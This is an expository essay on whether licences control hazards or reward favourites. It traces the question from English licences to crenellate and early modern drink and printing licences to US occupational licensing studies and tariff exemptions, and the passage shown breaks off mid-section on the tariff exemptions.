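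That claim may go back to the Carolingian kings, who ruled much of western Europe in the eighth and ninth centuries. In the Edict of Pîtres of 864, Charles the Bald ordered people who had built fortifications without his permission to pull them down, because their neighbours were being robbed. This was plainly hazard control, and Davis allows that licensing may have begun this way, but more than three centuries separate the edict from the first true English licences. *The Edict of Pîtres, Carolingian Defence against the Vikings* (2020) also finds serious problems with the standard account that traces the medieval castle to Charles's reign.

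### Platt's objection

The historian Colin Platt thought that Coulson's followers had gone too far. In *Revisionism in Castle Studies* (2007), he maintained that people built castles primarily for defence. In a separate article on the licences, he pointed out that they were spread unevenly across time and place, connected this with unrest and raids from the sea, and asked for unassailable evidence that the recipients wanted status.

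Bodiam Castle in Sussex is the famous test case. Triskele Heritage's *What is a Castle?* quotes Bodiam's licence of 1385, which gave the purpose as "the defence of the adjacent country, and the resistance to our enemies". People did fear a French invasion at the time. But Davis says other licences from those years don't mention enemies, and he wonders whether the owner used the scare to get a prestigious grant.

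He also replies, more generally, that Platt confused the reasons for building a wall with the reasons for seeking a licence. Frightened people could build without a licence, and walls without a garrison were poor protection. Westenhanger, a house in Kent licensed in 1343, fell in 1381 to raiders who came at night with ladders. In *Fortresses and fashion statements*, Andy King (2007) asked whether the gentry of Northumberland, the county most exposed to Scottish attack, had built their castles as much to match their neighbours as to defend against the Scots. According to Davis, King concluded that the licensed houses there were monuments to their owners' military careers.

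Davis is less convincing about geography. He argued that the licensed sites were spread more or less at random, apart from town walls on the coast, and that random patterns always look clustered. A statistical analysis in 2010 found a cluster around London and two weaker ones around Hull and Salisbury. The London cluster is only weak evidence for Platt's view, because Davis had predicted it on the grounds that courtiers wanted houses within a day's ride of Westminster.

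Creighton and Liddiard (2008), in *Fighting yesterday's battle*, complain that the argument over defence and symbolism is holding back the study of castles. That argument matters less to the history of licensing than it seems to. Even if Platt is right that most owners wanted real protection, kings still gave licences to people who asked for them and left unlicensed builders alone. If anything, Platt's claim would weaken the older view that licences controlled fortification, because strong walls would have been a more serious hazard than decorative ones and kings would have been allowing them.

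### A favour from the start

Of the three patterns (drift, favour from the start, and a lasting mixture of the two purposes), favour from the start fits England best. The firm action of Henry III's early years relied mainly on prohibitions and the reversal of wartime gains, and the restrictive licences of the 1260s were exceptions even then. This weakens the case for drift, in which control under Henry III gave way to compliments under Edward III. The St John fences and the wall at Moccas give somewhat more support to a mixture, but these are a handful of examples among more than 400 grants. The conclusion is least certain for the earliest years, since only ten licences survive from John's reign.

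The value of the favour changed over time. Edward III granted licences so freely before 1348 that even very minor gentry had them, and Davis thinks the licences lost some of their prestige as a result. The number granted fell sharply with the Black Death, from 26 in the six years to the end of 1348 to nine in the next six, and never fully recovered. Ambitious men came to prefer a deer park, and most later licences for private houses were part of a larger grant, as at Oxburgh.

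English licences to crenellate are therefore a poor example of a safety rule that decayed. They hardly count as licences in the modern sense, because people could usually build without one. For the same reason, favouritism did little harm, since a man without friends at court missed only the honour of a royal grant.

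## What happened when early modern states licensed risky trades?

Early modern governments often licensed people's livelihoods, unlike the medieval licences for battlements, and a trader without a licence risked prison or ruin. Licensed trades included selling drink and printing books in England, and trading furs in New France, the French colony along the St Lawrence River. England licensed the drink trade under two systems, one of which lasted for centuries and the other for four years.

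| Licence | Stated danger | Who granted it | Who received it | Was it sold? | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alehouses, from 1552 | Drunkenness and disorder | Local justices | Ale-sellers who gave a bond for good order | No | Parliament removed most beer-sellers from it in 1830 |
| Inns, 1617–21 | Overcharging, lack of supervision | Giles Mompesson, under a royal patent | Innkeepers, including people whose alehouses justices had closed | Yes, at no fixed price | The king cancelled it after complaints in Parliament |
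| Printing, 1662–79 and 1685–95 | Seditious and heretical books | Official censors, with a trade guild keeping the register | Mainly guild members | Members could sell printing rights to one another | Parliament let it lapse |
| Furs, from 1681 | Settlers leaving for the interior | Colonial officials | Merchants, officers and "a favoured few" | Yes | The Crown abolished it in 1696 and later revived it |

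### The justices and the alehouses

An Act of 1552 required anyone who kept an alehouse, which sold drink to local people, to get permission from the justices of the peace, the unpaid gentlemen who ran local courts and much of local government. Each keeper also had to enter into a recognisance, a bond that cost him money if he failed to keep order, so the condition directly addressed the hazard of disorder.

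Justices near London began taking these bonds at once. British History Online's *Middlesex Sessions Rolls* lists 312 from the summer of 1552, all taken by two justices, Sir Roger Cholmeley and Ralph Cholmeley.

Elsewhere the licences did less to control drinking. In April 1612 the two constables of Calne, a Wiltshire cloth town, asked the county justices to reduce the number of alehouses, because the keepers were competing to brew the strongest ale. They also complained that they couldn't punish drunkards, because most people liked the drinkers too much to testify against them (Mark Hailwood, *‘True and Principal Uses’*, 2014).

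According to Reviews in History's *Alehouses and Good Fellowship in Early Modern England*, Hailwood found that local governors were often alehouse customers themselves, which made enforcement harder. The University of Exeter's *People power stopped early attempts to ruin fun of the pub* reports that some drinkers swore at officials, attacked them or locked them out, and that the rules went unenforced in many areas. In another alehouse Act in 1627, the text of which is on British History Online, Parliament conceded that the 1552 law had not achieved the intended reform.

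This is stronger evidence of lax control than of favouritism. A justice who spared his neighbour's alehouse was granting a favour, but nobody would have had a reason to record it.

### Mompesson's inns

In 1617 Giles Mompesson, a relation of the king's favourite, Buckingham, obtained a patent to license inns. He had suggested the scheme himself, as a way to supervise innkeepers and stop them overcharging travellers. The justices of the peace had no power to license inns, so the assize judges, who toured the counties to hear serious cases, were to sign each licence, although they had no means of judging the inn.

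According to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 1*, Mompesson told the Commons that the king had first asked Francis Bacon, who was attorney general at the time, whether the plan was legal. Bacon did not want to decide alone, so the king also consulted several judges. The king asked four others, including two secretaries of state, whether the plan was a good idea, and they approved it. But the patent set no scale of charges, so Mompesson gained by granting as many licences as he could, at whatever price each innkeeper would pay. The money was supposed to go to the Exchequer, but he seems to have kept most of it.

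In the worst abuse, Mompesson used a safety measure to find customers. Under the patent, he received certificates naming alehouse-keepers whom justices had shut down for bad behaviour, a record that should have counted against them as applicants. British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 3* records a committee's finding that he used the certificates to turn these people into innkeepers. When justices objected, he threatened them with the Privy Council, the king's chief advisers.

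Mompesson also started proceedings against 4,000 people for keeping unlicensed inns or for the prices they charged for horse feed, but brought only two cases to trial. He most likely wanted them to settle. John Pym, a member of the Commons, accused him of taking money to leave people alone. Sir Edward Coke, the lawyer who presented the Commons' findings, said that Mompesson had got hundreds of poor men outlawed, and that reversing an outlawry was expensive.

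These claims came from Mompesson's accusers, and he fled before the Lords could hear his defence. The case against him is still fairly strong, because the Lords heard witnesses on oath, and he had already offered to make amends and admitted to the Commons that he devised the scheme. His two fellow commissioners look less guilty, since the Lords found that he had only used their names. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the closed alehouses reopened as inns, so the scale of that abuse is uncertain.

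A second patent, in 1618, covered alehouses. Justices still granted the licences, but two patentees watched for keepers who broke their bonds, and half a dozen courtiers, including Buckingham's brother Christopher Villiers, were to share the forfeited money. The patentees then sold their rights town by town and county by county, according to a May 1621 report to the Commons (available on British History Online).

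Justices in many places had granted licences too freely, and King James complained in 1616 that alehouses sheltered thieves. But he tried to fix this by giving the supervision to people who made money from it.

### The Parliament of 1621

On 26 March 1621 James told the Lords that he would strike both patents "dead", along with a third for making gold and silver thread. He would leave the alehouses to the justices "as before", in the words of the Lords' journal on British History Online. That afternoon the Lords sentenced Mompesson in his absence to lose his knighthood, pay a fine of £10,000 and be imprisoned for life. He was the first person ruined when the two Houses revived a joint criminal power they had not used since the middle of the fifteenth century, according to Tite's *The Development of English Parliamentary Judicature, 1604-1626*. Bacon, by then lord chancellor, fell soon afterwards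 over bribes he had taken as a judge.

Inns did not return to the control of a licensing official. In 1621 Sir James Ley, a senior judge, instructed an assize court that any man of good character could open an inn in a suitable place without a royal licence. *Ale-houses, &c*, a justices' manual held by the Maryland State Archives, preserves his advice. The courts could still fine or close disorderly inns, so control now came after the harm instead of before it. They could also act if there were more inns than people needed and the new ones hurt "ancient and well governed" rivals. That second ground protected incumbents, even though no patentee was collecting fees.

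Parliament made the change more general with the Statute of Monopolies in 1624. The Act voided most royal grants of a sole right to make or sell something, and royal permissions to do what a statute forbade. It exempted patents of up to 14 years for new inventions, along with several existing interests, including glassmaking and printing.

### Printers and censors

The exception for printing preserved a monopoly that the government found useful. The Stationers' Company, London's guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned the right to print each book. In 1662, two years after the monarchy was restored, Parliament used that register against sedition.

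The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* begins with a complaint that many people had recently begun printing and selling seditious pamphlets. It required private publishers, with some exceptions, to register a book with the Stationers' Company before printing it. According to Gale, an official censor also had to approve the text, and the printer had to include the licence in the book. The Act kept a limit on the number of printers set by a royal decree of 1637, according to WordDisk's *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*.

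*Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) describes how the Act tied censorship to the Stationers' economic interests. The register entry that helped officials trace a dangerous book also gave a member of the Stationers' Company the sole right to print it, which he could sell to another member. The government had few people of its own to search printing shops, but the Stationers had a strong reason to hunt for illegal presses because those presses undersold them.

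The Stationers' interests did not always match the king's. Pirated schoolbooks cost the Stationers money, though they posed no threat to the king. A seditious pamphlet might threaten him and cost the Stationers nothing, or even earn one of them a profit. One would therefore expect a guild with search powers to pursue piracy more eagerly than sedition.

In a 1694 memorandum, the philosopher John Locke went through the law point by point and attacked both parts of the system. His practical objections, according to Free Speech History's *1695*, were that the Company's monopoly made books worse and more expensive, and that officials could search any house on suspicion. He also thought that a man should have "liberty to print whatever he would speak" and answer in court afterwards if he broke the law. This was close to Ley's treatment of inns, which replaced permission in advance with punishment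 for harm.

The Act had already lapsed once, from 1679 to 1685. In the 1690s Parliament extended it twice for short periods, and complaints grew each time. In April 1695 Edward Clarke, a member of the Commons who corresponded with Locke, met representatives of the Lords, and they agreed to leave the Act out of a bill renewing other laws. It expired in May, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. EBSCO describes the lapse as deliberate inaction by the Commons.

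Historians disagree about why the Commons let the Licensing Act lapse. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay, in a passage quoted by Kazan, thought the members' stated objections all concerned details, not the principle of a free press. More recent scholars, such as Raymond Astbury, give Locke a larger role. Both could be right, because Locke could have opposed censorship on principle and still expected members to care more about overpriced books. If Macaulay is right about the members' motives, favours to the Stationers helped end the censorship those favours were meant to support.

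The Stationers lobbied for new protection after the licensing system lapsed. In 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, which created a copyright that did not depend on a censor's approval. Parliament could evidently have kept the trade's property rights separate from the control of sedition all along. The 1662 system combined the two from the start, so it is better described as a lasting mixture of hazard control and reward than as hazard control that gradually became a reward.

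### Permits for the fur trade

The French Crown was worried because so many young men were leaving its settlements in Canada to trade for furs in the interior, and because they were sending back more beaver than France could sell. In 1681 it introduced a limited number of yearly permits, called *congés*, and threatened severe penalties for the *coureurs de bois* ("runners of the woods") who went to trade without one.

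The usual figure is 25 fur-trade permits a year, each allowing three men to travel. If that is right, 75 men a year could travel legally. Alloprof's *The Fur Trade After 1663*, a page for Quebec schools, gives both numbers and says the permits went to merchants or military officers.

Accounts of who benefited differ somewhat. The French national library, BnF, describes the recipients as "a favoured few", while Western Michigan University states that the sale of permits helped support the poor. Both could be right if, as a familiar story has it, officials gave permits to well-born families who had fallen on hard times, and the families sold them to working traders. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence against Mompesson. It is also unclear whether needy families were part of the plan in 1681 or came in later, and only the latter would be drift.

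Selling a permit did not necessarily defeat its purpose. If the danger was that too many men would leave, it hardly mattered which 75 went, and a widow who sold her permit to a trader did not increase the number of canoes going upriver. Officials could therefore give out permits as pensions without weakening the cap. They could not do the same with alehouse licences, which were meant to keep disorderly people from running alehouses.

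The cap failed because men went on trading illegally. The Crown abolished the permits in 1696, when the French market was still oversupplied with beaver. It later set up posts and garrisons in Indigenous territory, and at times it gave post commanders the trade as part of their pay. The commanders could lease it to traders for a fee. Permits also returned. Officials refused one to the trader Joseph La France because he had been selling brandy to Indigenous people, which looks like an attempt to control a hazard by excluding one trader. In 1739 he set off for Hudson Bay to join the English traders instead.

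### Why the alehouse licence outlived the inn patent

The most obvious difference between the two English drink licences was whether the person granting them profited. A justice earned no more by licensing a bad alehouse than by closing it, and he might have to deal with the brawls there. Mompesson was paid for every licence and lived far from most of the inns. He also decided whom to prosecute and profited when they settled, so an innkeeper who refused to pay him had nobody local to appeal to.

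Under the alehouse patent of 1618, the justices still chose the licence-holders, yet it was also hated and ended on the same day as Mompesson's patent for inns. So his choice of innkeepers can't have been the only reason the inns patent failed. Both patents let private people profit from enforcement, and both insulted the justices by implying that country gentlemen couldn't keep order in their own neighbourhoods.

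A licensing system could survive even when the people enforcing it profited. The Stationers also gained by policing their rivals, and their system was in force for 27 years in total. It rested on an Act of Parliament, whereas the drink patents rested on the king's authority, and he could cancel them by proclamation. The justices also drew their powers from an Act, and many of them or their relations sat in the Commons. When Parliament attacked Mompesson, it was defending its own members' authority as well as the public.

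The long survival of the alehouse licence is therefore weak evidence that justices used it fairly. They may have kept it mainly because they were powerful, since the complaints from Calne and the admission of 1627 give little sign that licensing worked. Better evidence in their favour comes from a wave of closures in 1786–87, when licensed houses were shut without compensation. Sidney and Beatrice Webb rediscovered these closures in old provincial newspapers, according to The Spectator (1903). So after more than two centuries, an alehouse licence had still not become property that its holder could keep regardless of conduct or public need.

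Parliament eventually took away much of this discretion. Under the Beer Act of 1830, any householder who paid the local tax for poor relief could buy a licence to sell beer from the tax authorities without asking a justice, as Family Tree Forum's *Court Sessions and Victuallers' Licences* explains. Justices could therefore no longer favour a friend or refuse someone they knew to be dangerous.

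## Do occupational licences protect the public or the people who hold them?

In the United States, most of the people who license barbers, dentists and estate agents work in those occupations themselves, whereas the English justices who licensed alehouses did not usually sell ale. State legislatures choose which occupations need a licence, then leave most of the regulation to a licensing board for each profession. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work*, these boards are typically made up of members of the profession, most of whom come from its trade associations. In return for regulating themselves, professions are supposed to keep the public safe.

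About 20% of American workers hold an occupational licence, twice the share who belong to a union, according to *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a working paper by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). In 1950, licensing laws covered about 6% of workers. If states had passed no new laws since then, growth in jobs that already required a licence would have raised that share to only about 12%.

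A licensing board controls entry to an occupation by checking each applicant's training and usually requiring an exam. It also enforces standards of practice and can discipline members who behave badly. Requirements vary greatly between occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) contrasts truck drivers, who must pass a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, with electricians, who need several years of classes and apprenticeship.

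Most of these licences have no numerical cap and are formally close to rule-based. But some boards may have created unofficial quotas by adjusting exam pass rates. Board members often compete with the people they examine, which is partly why the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board of practising dentists had no automatic immunity from antitrust law.

States also have two milder options. Under certification, anybody may do the work, but only people who qualify may use the job title. Under registration, workers must tell the state that they are practising but don't have to pass anything. Neither has ever covered as much as 1% of workers.

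### Why states began licensing

In 1952 the Council of State Governments told a story, possibly invented, about tradesmen who asked a governor to license their trade. When the governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly, they said they wanted "a little of each".

The historical evidence mostly supports the tradesmen's view. Carollo and colleagues collected the dates on which 48 states and the federal government began regulating more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. To measure danger, they scored each occupation on how serious a worker's mistakes could be and how much freedom the worker had to make decisions. They scored the complexity of the work and contact with the public separately. Workers in a licensed job might describe it as riskier because it is licensed, so the researchers predicted the scores from written descriptions of the tasks.

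In 2020, an occupation one standard deviation above average on the danger score was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. Complexity had a similar effect, and contact with the public had a slightly larger one. Every state licenses barbers, although they score well below average on both danger and complexity.

States also tended to regulate the most dangerous work first. They regulated lawyers, pharmacists and physicians early, and hairdressers and manicurists later. By about 1950, newly regulated occupations were no riskier than the average job. A legislature that cared only about safety would follow the same order, so this decline in risk doesn't by itself show that licensing had drifted away from protecting the public. The average danger of newly regulated work rose again after 1950, partly because new and riskier jobs had appeared.

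The better evidence of self-interest comes from the timing of the laws. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine professions, including nursing, accounting and dentistry. Within five years of an association's founding, the profession was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated in that state than in states without one. The states showed no sign of a difference in the years just before. But the founding of state associations had no visible effect for civil engineers, whose main society at first opposed licensing.

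However, an association may not be an outside cause of a law, because people may have founded it as part of a campaign for that law. Maryland's nurses, who organised in 1903, wrote in 1906 that registration had been the main early work of nearly all the nursing associations. Either way, the result suggests that organised practitioners helped bring about the laws.

Competition from immigrants mattered too. The researchers predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state by assuming that they would settle where earlier arrivals from the same country had settled, and take the jobs their compatriots held in other states. This prediction doesn't depend on how welcoming a particular state was to foreign workers in a given occupation. Between 1870 and 1940, one extra predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11%. That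 is a modest effect, since an inflow that large would roughly double the size of many occupations. But the motive to limit this competition is sometimes visible in the laws themselves, many of which required licence-holders to be American citizens or to speak English.

### The case for a public purpose

Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, viewed the early licensing laws more favourably. They studied 11 occupations between 1880 and 1930, when Americans were moving to cities and new scientific knowledge was making professional work harder to judge. People in small towns knew their doctors' reputations, but patients in cities needed some other assurance, which a licence could provide.

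They pointed out that most of the usual evidence for capture fits this explanation equally well. If licensing keeps out quacks, there will be fewer practitioners, they will earn more, and honest practitioners will campaign for it. The two explanations differ mainly on whether the quality of the service improves, which is hard to measure.

Law and Kim found that more urban states licensed sooner, as their explanation predicts. When they tested each occupation separately, the relationship was statistically significant for only four: architects, lawyers, physicians and veterinarians. They also found that licensing slowed the growth of only four occupations: architects, physicians and veterinarians again, and dentists. In the published article, Law and Kim (2005) concluded that regulation in this period arose to improve markets, whereas most earlier studies had attributed it to a wish to restrict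 competition.

The urban part of this argument has not held up well. Carollo and colleagues studied 78 occupations over roughly the same period. After accounting for the number of practitioners and other differences between states, they found that more urban states regulated slightly later. Their finding that states regulated risky work first better supports the view that licensing served a public purpose.

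The two studies also interpret the same fact differently. Both found that states licensed an occupation sooner if it had more workers. Law and Kim take this as a sign of the workers' political strength. Carollo and colleagues take it mainly as a sign that the occupation was big enough to pay for a board. The number of workers alone cannot settle which interpretation is right.

The finding that most early licences didn't reduce entry is evidence against the view that they were simply cartels. But a licence can change who enters an occupation without changing how many people do. The predicted number of immigrants was a good guide to how many actually joined an occupation, but it became less accurate once the occupation was regulated. Licences seem to have shielded native-born workers from some foreign competition, even in occupations that kept growing.

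States seldom repeal occupational licences. They later replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with full licensing. They permanently dropped fewer than 5% of the regulations in the data, mostly through court decisions or built-in expiry dates. Some of the dropped regulations covered trades that had nearly vanished, such as watchmaking. Danger has surely fallen in more than a few occupations since 1870, so hazard control alone is a poor explanation for this pattern, and inertia may explain some of it.

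### What a licence costs, and who pays

Kleiner and Soltas estimated the modern effects of licensing by comparing states with different rules, such as Minnesota, which licenses dental assistants, and Wisconsin, which does not. They used a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 to examine whether pay and employment differed when an occupation had an unusually large share of licensed workers in a state, compared with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in that state.

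Going from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, and cut employment by 29%. It also added about 0.4 years of schooling and delayed young people's entry into the occupation by more than 0.4 years.

Higher wages and fewer workers could still be good for everyone if customers were getting much better service. To find out, Kleiner and Soltas inferred people's gains and losses from their behaviour. If the higher wage made up for the cost of training, people would not avoid the occupation. If customers valued the improvement in quality by more than the rise in price, they would spend more on the service in total. For a small change in licensing, the effect on the occupation's value to society is approximately

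(1/σ) × Δlog *s* + [(1 + η) / (η(ε − 1))] × Δlog *B*

where *s* is the share of all workers who are in the occupation and *B* is its total wage bill. The first part is the effect on workers and the second is the effect on customers. The other letters describe how people respond: σ is how readily workers change occupation, ε is how readily customers switch to other services, and 1/η is how much workers' hours respond to pay. Kleiner and Soltas took σ and ε from earlier research, and their conclusions held for a range of plausible values.

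Employment and the wage bill both fell, so workers and customers both lost. The total loss was about 12% of the occupation's value, and workers bore about 70% of it. Customers thought the service was better, but this offset only 80% of the price increase.

Workers lose most from licensing, a policy that supposedly protects them, because their higher wages cover only about 60% of what the required training costs in money and lost time. But most licensing laws excuse at least some existing practitioners from the new requirements, and those practitioners get the higher wages without the cost of training. The people who gain from a new licence are therefore mostly those already working when it is introduced, while those who enter later bear the cost.

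These figures have limits that matter for dangerous work. Many workers describe their licences incorrectly, which probably exaggerates the size of the effects. Only 66% of licensed practical nurses, for instance, said in the survey that they had a government licence. More importantly, the method counts only benefits that customers recognise and pay for. A customer may not pay extra for a builder who takes care not to drop bricks on passers-by, so the results leave out the safety of passers-by.

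The 12% loss also applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Doctors and lawyers need a licence everywhere, so there are no unlicensed states to compare them with. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states licensed. Extending that trend, they estimated that licensing raises what customers will pay by 50% in occupations that every state licenses and by nothing in occupations that no state licenses. The 50% increase would make licensing worthwhile in the first group. Carollo and colleagues give this extrapolation some support, because their scores for danger, complexity and contact with the public explain about 30% of the differences between occupations in how much customers value licensing.

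### Do customers care?

Customers' hiring choices can show directly whether they value a licence. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) studied more than a million requests for home services, such as painting and renovation, on a large American website. Professionals sent quotes, and customers saw each professional's price, reviews and, in some cases, a badge confirming a licence.

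The website showed the badge only after it had checked the licence, which typically took about six days and varied more or less at random. The researchers could therefore compare the same professional just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, whereas a first review raised that chance immediately.

They also surveyed people who had recently paid for home improvements. Fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing a professional. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract.

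This doesn't show that licences are useless. A customer who assumes that every electrician has a licence will ignore the badge. The professionals also held the same licence before and after the badge appeared, so the comparison measures the effect of advertising a licence, not of holding one.

The researchers therefore also compared states with stricter and looser requirements. Stricter requirements were associated with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more customers returning to the website. In the published version, Farronato and colleagues (2024) state the first result less strongly, writing that demand responds more to reviews than to licences. They add some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes.

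Reviews are a reasonable measure of whether a painter was tidy and punctual, but a poor one of whether wiring will start a fire in ten years. Farronato and colleagues accept this, and say their data could also miss very rare but very harmful mistakes. Such mistakes matter most when a licence is meant to control danger.

### The midwives

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American childbirth a century ago. Most women gave birth at home under the care of a doctor or a midwife, so it was much easier than in a modern hospital to trace a death to one person's care. Twenty-two states licensed midwives at some point between 1900 and 1940.

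*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared maternal deaths before and after states began licensing midwives, using 1,296 annual state records. Licensing reduced deaths by 7–8%, at a time when about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and only their patients benefited, those women's risk of death fell by about 18%.

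The researchers found no similar fall in deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Those deaths should also have fallen if growing knowledge of germs, rather than the laws, explained the decline in mothers' deaths. Nor were mothers' deaths already declining faster in states that were about to pass a law. The effect also seemed stronger in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

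Licensing cut deaths by about 5% even in the eight states, of the 18 with usable data, where a midwife could qualify after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Deaths seem to have fallen further in states that required a diploma from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may have come from simple advice about cleanliness and when to call a doctor. More than 20 years before it required a licence, North Carolina required midwives to wash their hands before touching a patient.

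The politics behind these laws were much less admirable. Doctors led the campaign against midwives, blaming them for fatal infections, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than mothers attended by trained midwives, partly because doctors carried infections from their other patients. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. In several states a medical board examined midwives, so doctors were judging their competitors.

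Licence conditions in several states banned midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, and some states required them to call a doctor if labour went wrong. These rules protected mothers, but they also reserved the difficult and presumably better-paid work for doctors. This is close to Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, except that here we have good evidence that the law worked.

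Law and Kim found something similar for doctors' own licences. States with stricter medical licensing had fewer deaths among infants, mothers and people with appendicitis, but not fewer deaths overall or from cancer. Anderson and colleagues point out that the result for mothers rests on only two years of data, 1920 and 1930, so other changes could explain it. Malpractice suits also increased, apparently because licensing made it clearer what a competent doctor should do, which helped patients to sue. Doctors hated these suits, so the increase is hard to explain as a favour to them.

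In all these successes, patients could not judge the practitioner, a mistake could kill, and there was little or no effective regulation beforehand. Tightening an existing licence has a much weaker record. In research that Anderson and colleagues review, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Banning nurse practitioners from prescribing certain drugs made children's check-ups more expensive without reducing infant deaths.

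A new licence can also let more people into a market and make a service easier to obtain, if the alternative is a ban or legal uncertainty. Kiser (2024) used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study what happened when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. The increase was largest among low-risk pregnancies, so the results are weaker evidence on whether riskier births at home would be safe.

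### Strict at the door, lenient inside

All these studies measure the effects of licensing laws on wages, prices or deaths without examining how the boards work. For her 2025 book *The Licensing Racket*, Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions.

She found that boards made entry harder over time and defended their control over their trades. When African-style hair braiding became popular, for example, cosmetology boards tried to bring it under their licence. This limited the number of licensed braiders and raised the price.

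The same boards were much gentler with their own members. They put little effort into finding misconduct, and when they found it they often protected the careers of people whom Allensworth calls "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers". Her examples include doctors who traded drugs for sex. She blames a lack of money and information, and also sympathy, since board members can easily imagine being in a colleague's position. According to Vanderbilt Law School's account, doctors and lawyers who keep their licences after a serious offence often can't get work at good hospitals or firms, and end up serving people with less choice, such as prisoners and the uninsured.

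The combination of strict entry tests and lenient disciplinary hearings suggests that boards do not care mainly about danger. If they did, they would surely worry more about a surgeon who had already harmed patients than about a hair braider who had not taken a cosmetology course. Each practice could still be innocent on its own, since a strict test may keep out incompetent people and a lenient hearing may reflect a proper reluctance to destroy somebody's livelihood without strong proof.

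Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how boards come to go easy on dangerous practitioners. Allensworth could hear the reasons board members gave and see how little they knew when they voted. The behaviour is also hard to dismiss as the work of one bad board, because it was found across 28 professions. But this method can't be used to measure how often boards are lenient, since observers are likely to remember shocking cases better than those in which a board quickly removes a bad dentist. It also can't be used to determine whether a panel of civil servants with the same small budget would do better. To answer those questions, a researcher would need to collect every complaint made to a large set of boards, grade each by seriousness, and compare the penalties with those from regulators run by outsiders.

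Allensworth would keep licensing for work that is dangerous and needs professional judgement, which is roughly where the other studies find benefits. She also notes that for people from poor or marginalised groups who qualify, the licence is part of what makes the job worth having. Some economists have found that licences also help minority workers show customers that they are competent. These benefits to licence-holders partly depend on keeping other people out.

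### Favouring a trade and favouring a friend

Nearly all of this evidence concerns favours to a whole group. When a state excuses existing barbers from a new exam, all of them gain, even those with no political connections. When a board demands 1,000 hours of training that has little to do with safety, it keeps out everyone who hasn't done the hours, including relatives of board members. It would be personal favouritism if the board waived the hours for a relative.

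These two kinds of favouritism need different evidence. Researchers can detect favours to a group by comparing states with and without a licence, as Kleiner and Soltas did. None of these studies compared equally competent applicants with different connections, so they provide very little evidence about whether boards reward friends.

Favouritism is probably less common at the point of entry. A written exam with a published pass mark leaves little room for personal favours, even if the pass mark is unreasonably high. Vaguer requirements leave more room. Mississippi judged its midwives on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam, so an official who disliked an applicant could easily have found her lacking in one of them. Discipline leaves the most room, because boards decide each case on its facts and may know the person involved. The board members Allensworth describes seem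 to have been lenient towards colleagues in general, but a study of penalties could test whether they were more lenient towards former officers of the professional association.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires proof of both influence and harm, and the evidence falls short of it even for whole professions. In Carollo and colleagues' data, the founding of an association affected regulation most for accountants, nurses and pharmacists, and less for architects, dentists and real estate brokers. That is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether regulating those professions hurt the public. The best evidence of harm is Kleiner and Soltas's estimate, which is an average across occupations that only some states license. Influence and harm quite likely coincide in some occupations, and barbers and cosmetologists are obvious candidates, but none of these studies shows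 both for a single occupation.

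## When officials can choose, do connected applicants win, and does danger rise?

The best available comparison of similar applicants with different connections comes from tariff exemptions, which are unrelated to safety. In 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing imports from China and let American firms request exemptions, one product at a time. Officials had wide discretion over thousands of requests, and researchers could look up both the decisions and the firms' political donations.

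### Tariff exemptions

The Office of the United States Trade Representative, the president's trade office, received more than 50,000 requests for tariff exemptions. It published three criteria: whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the firm could buy the product outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. Officials told GAO, Congress's auditor, that no single factor was essential. They refused about 87% of requests. Firms could not appeal, according to Lehigh University's *Politically Connected Corporations Received More Exemptions from U.S. Tariffs on Chinese Imports*.

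In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies. The trade office approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%. They estimated how a firm's chance of approval varied with its lobbying and donations, both relative to its assets, while holding constant its size, profits, investment, industry and type of product.

They counted only donations from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs. Share prices of affected firms fell when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests investors had not expected them. So firms are unlikely to have made these donations to win exemptions.

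An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, and more lobbying raised it by 2.15 points. The average chance of approval was 14.6%, so a one-standard-deviation increase in donations would bring it to about 18.5% if the money went to Republicans and about 11.2% if it went to Democrats. Portside presented these figures as the chances of firms that had made significant donations to each party. They are better read as model estimates than as approval rates for two separate groups, because about three-quarters of the requests from donor firms came from firms that gave to both parties.

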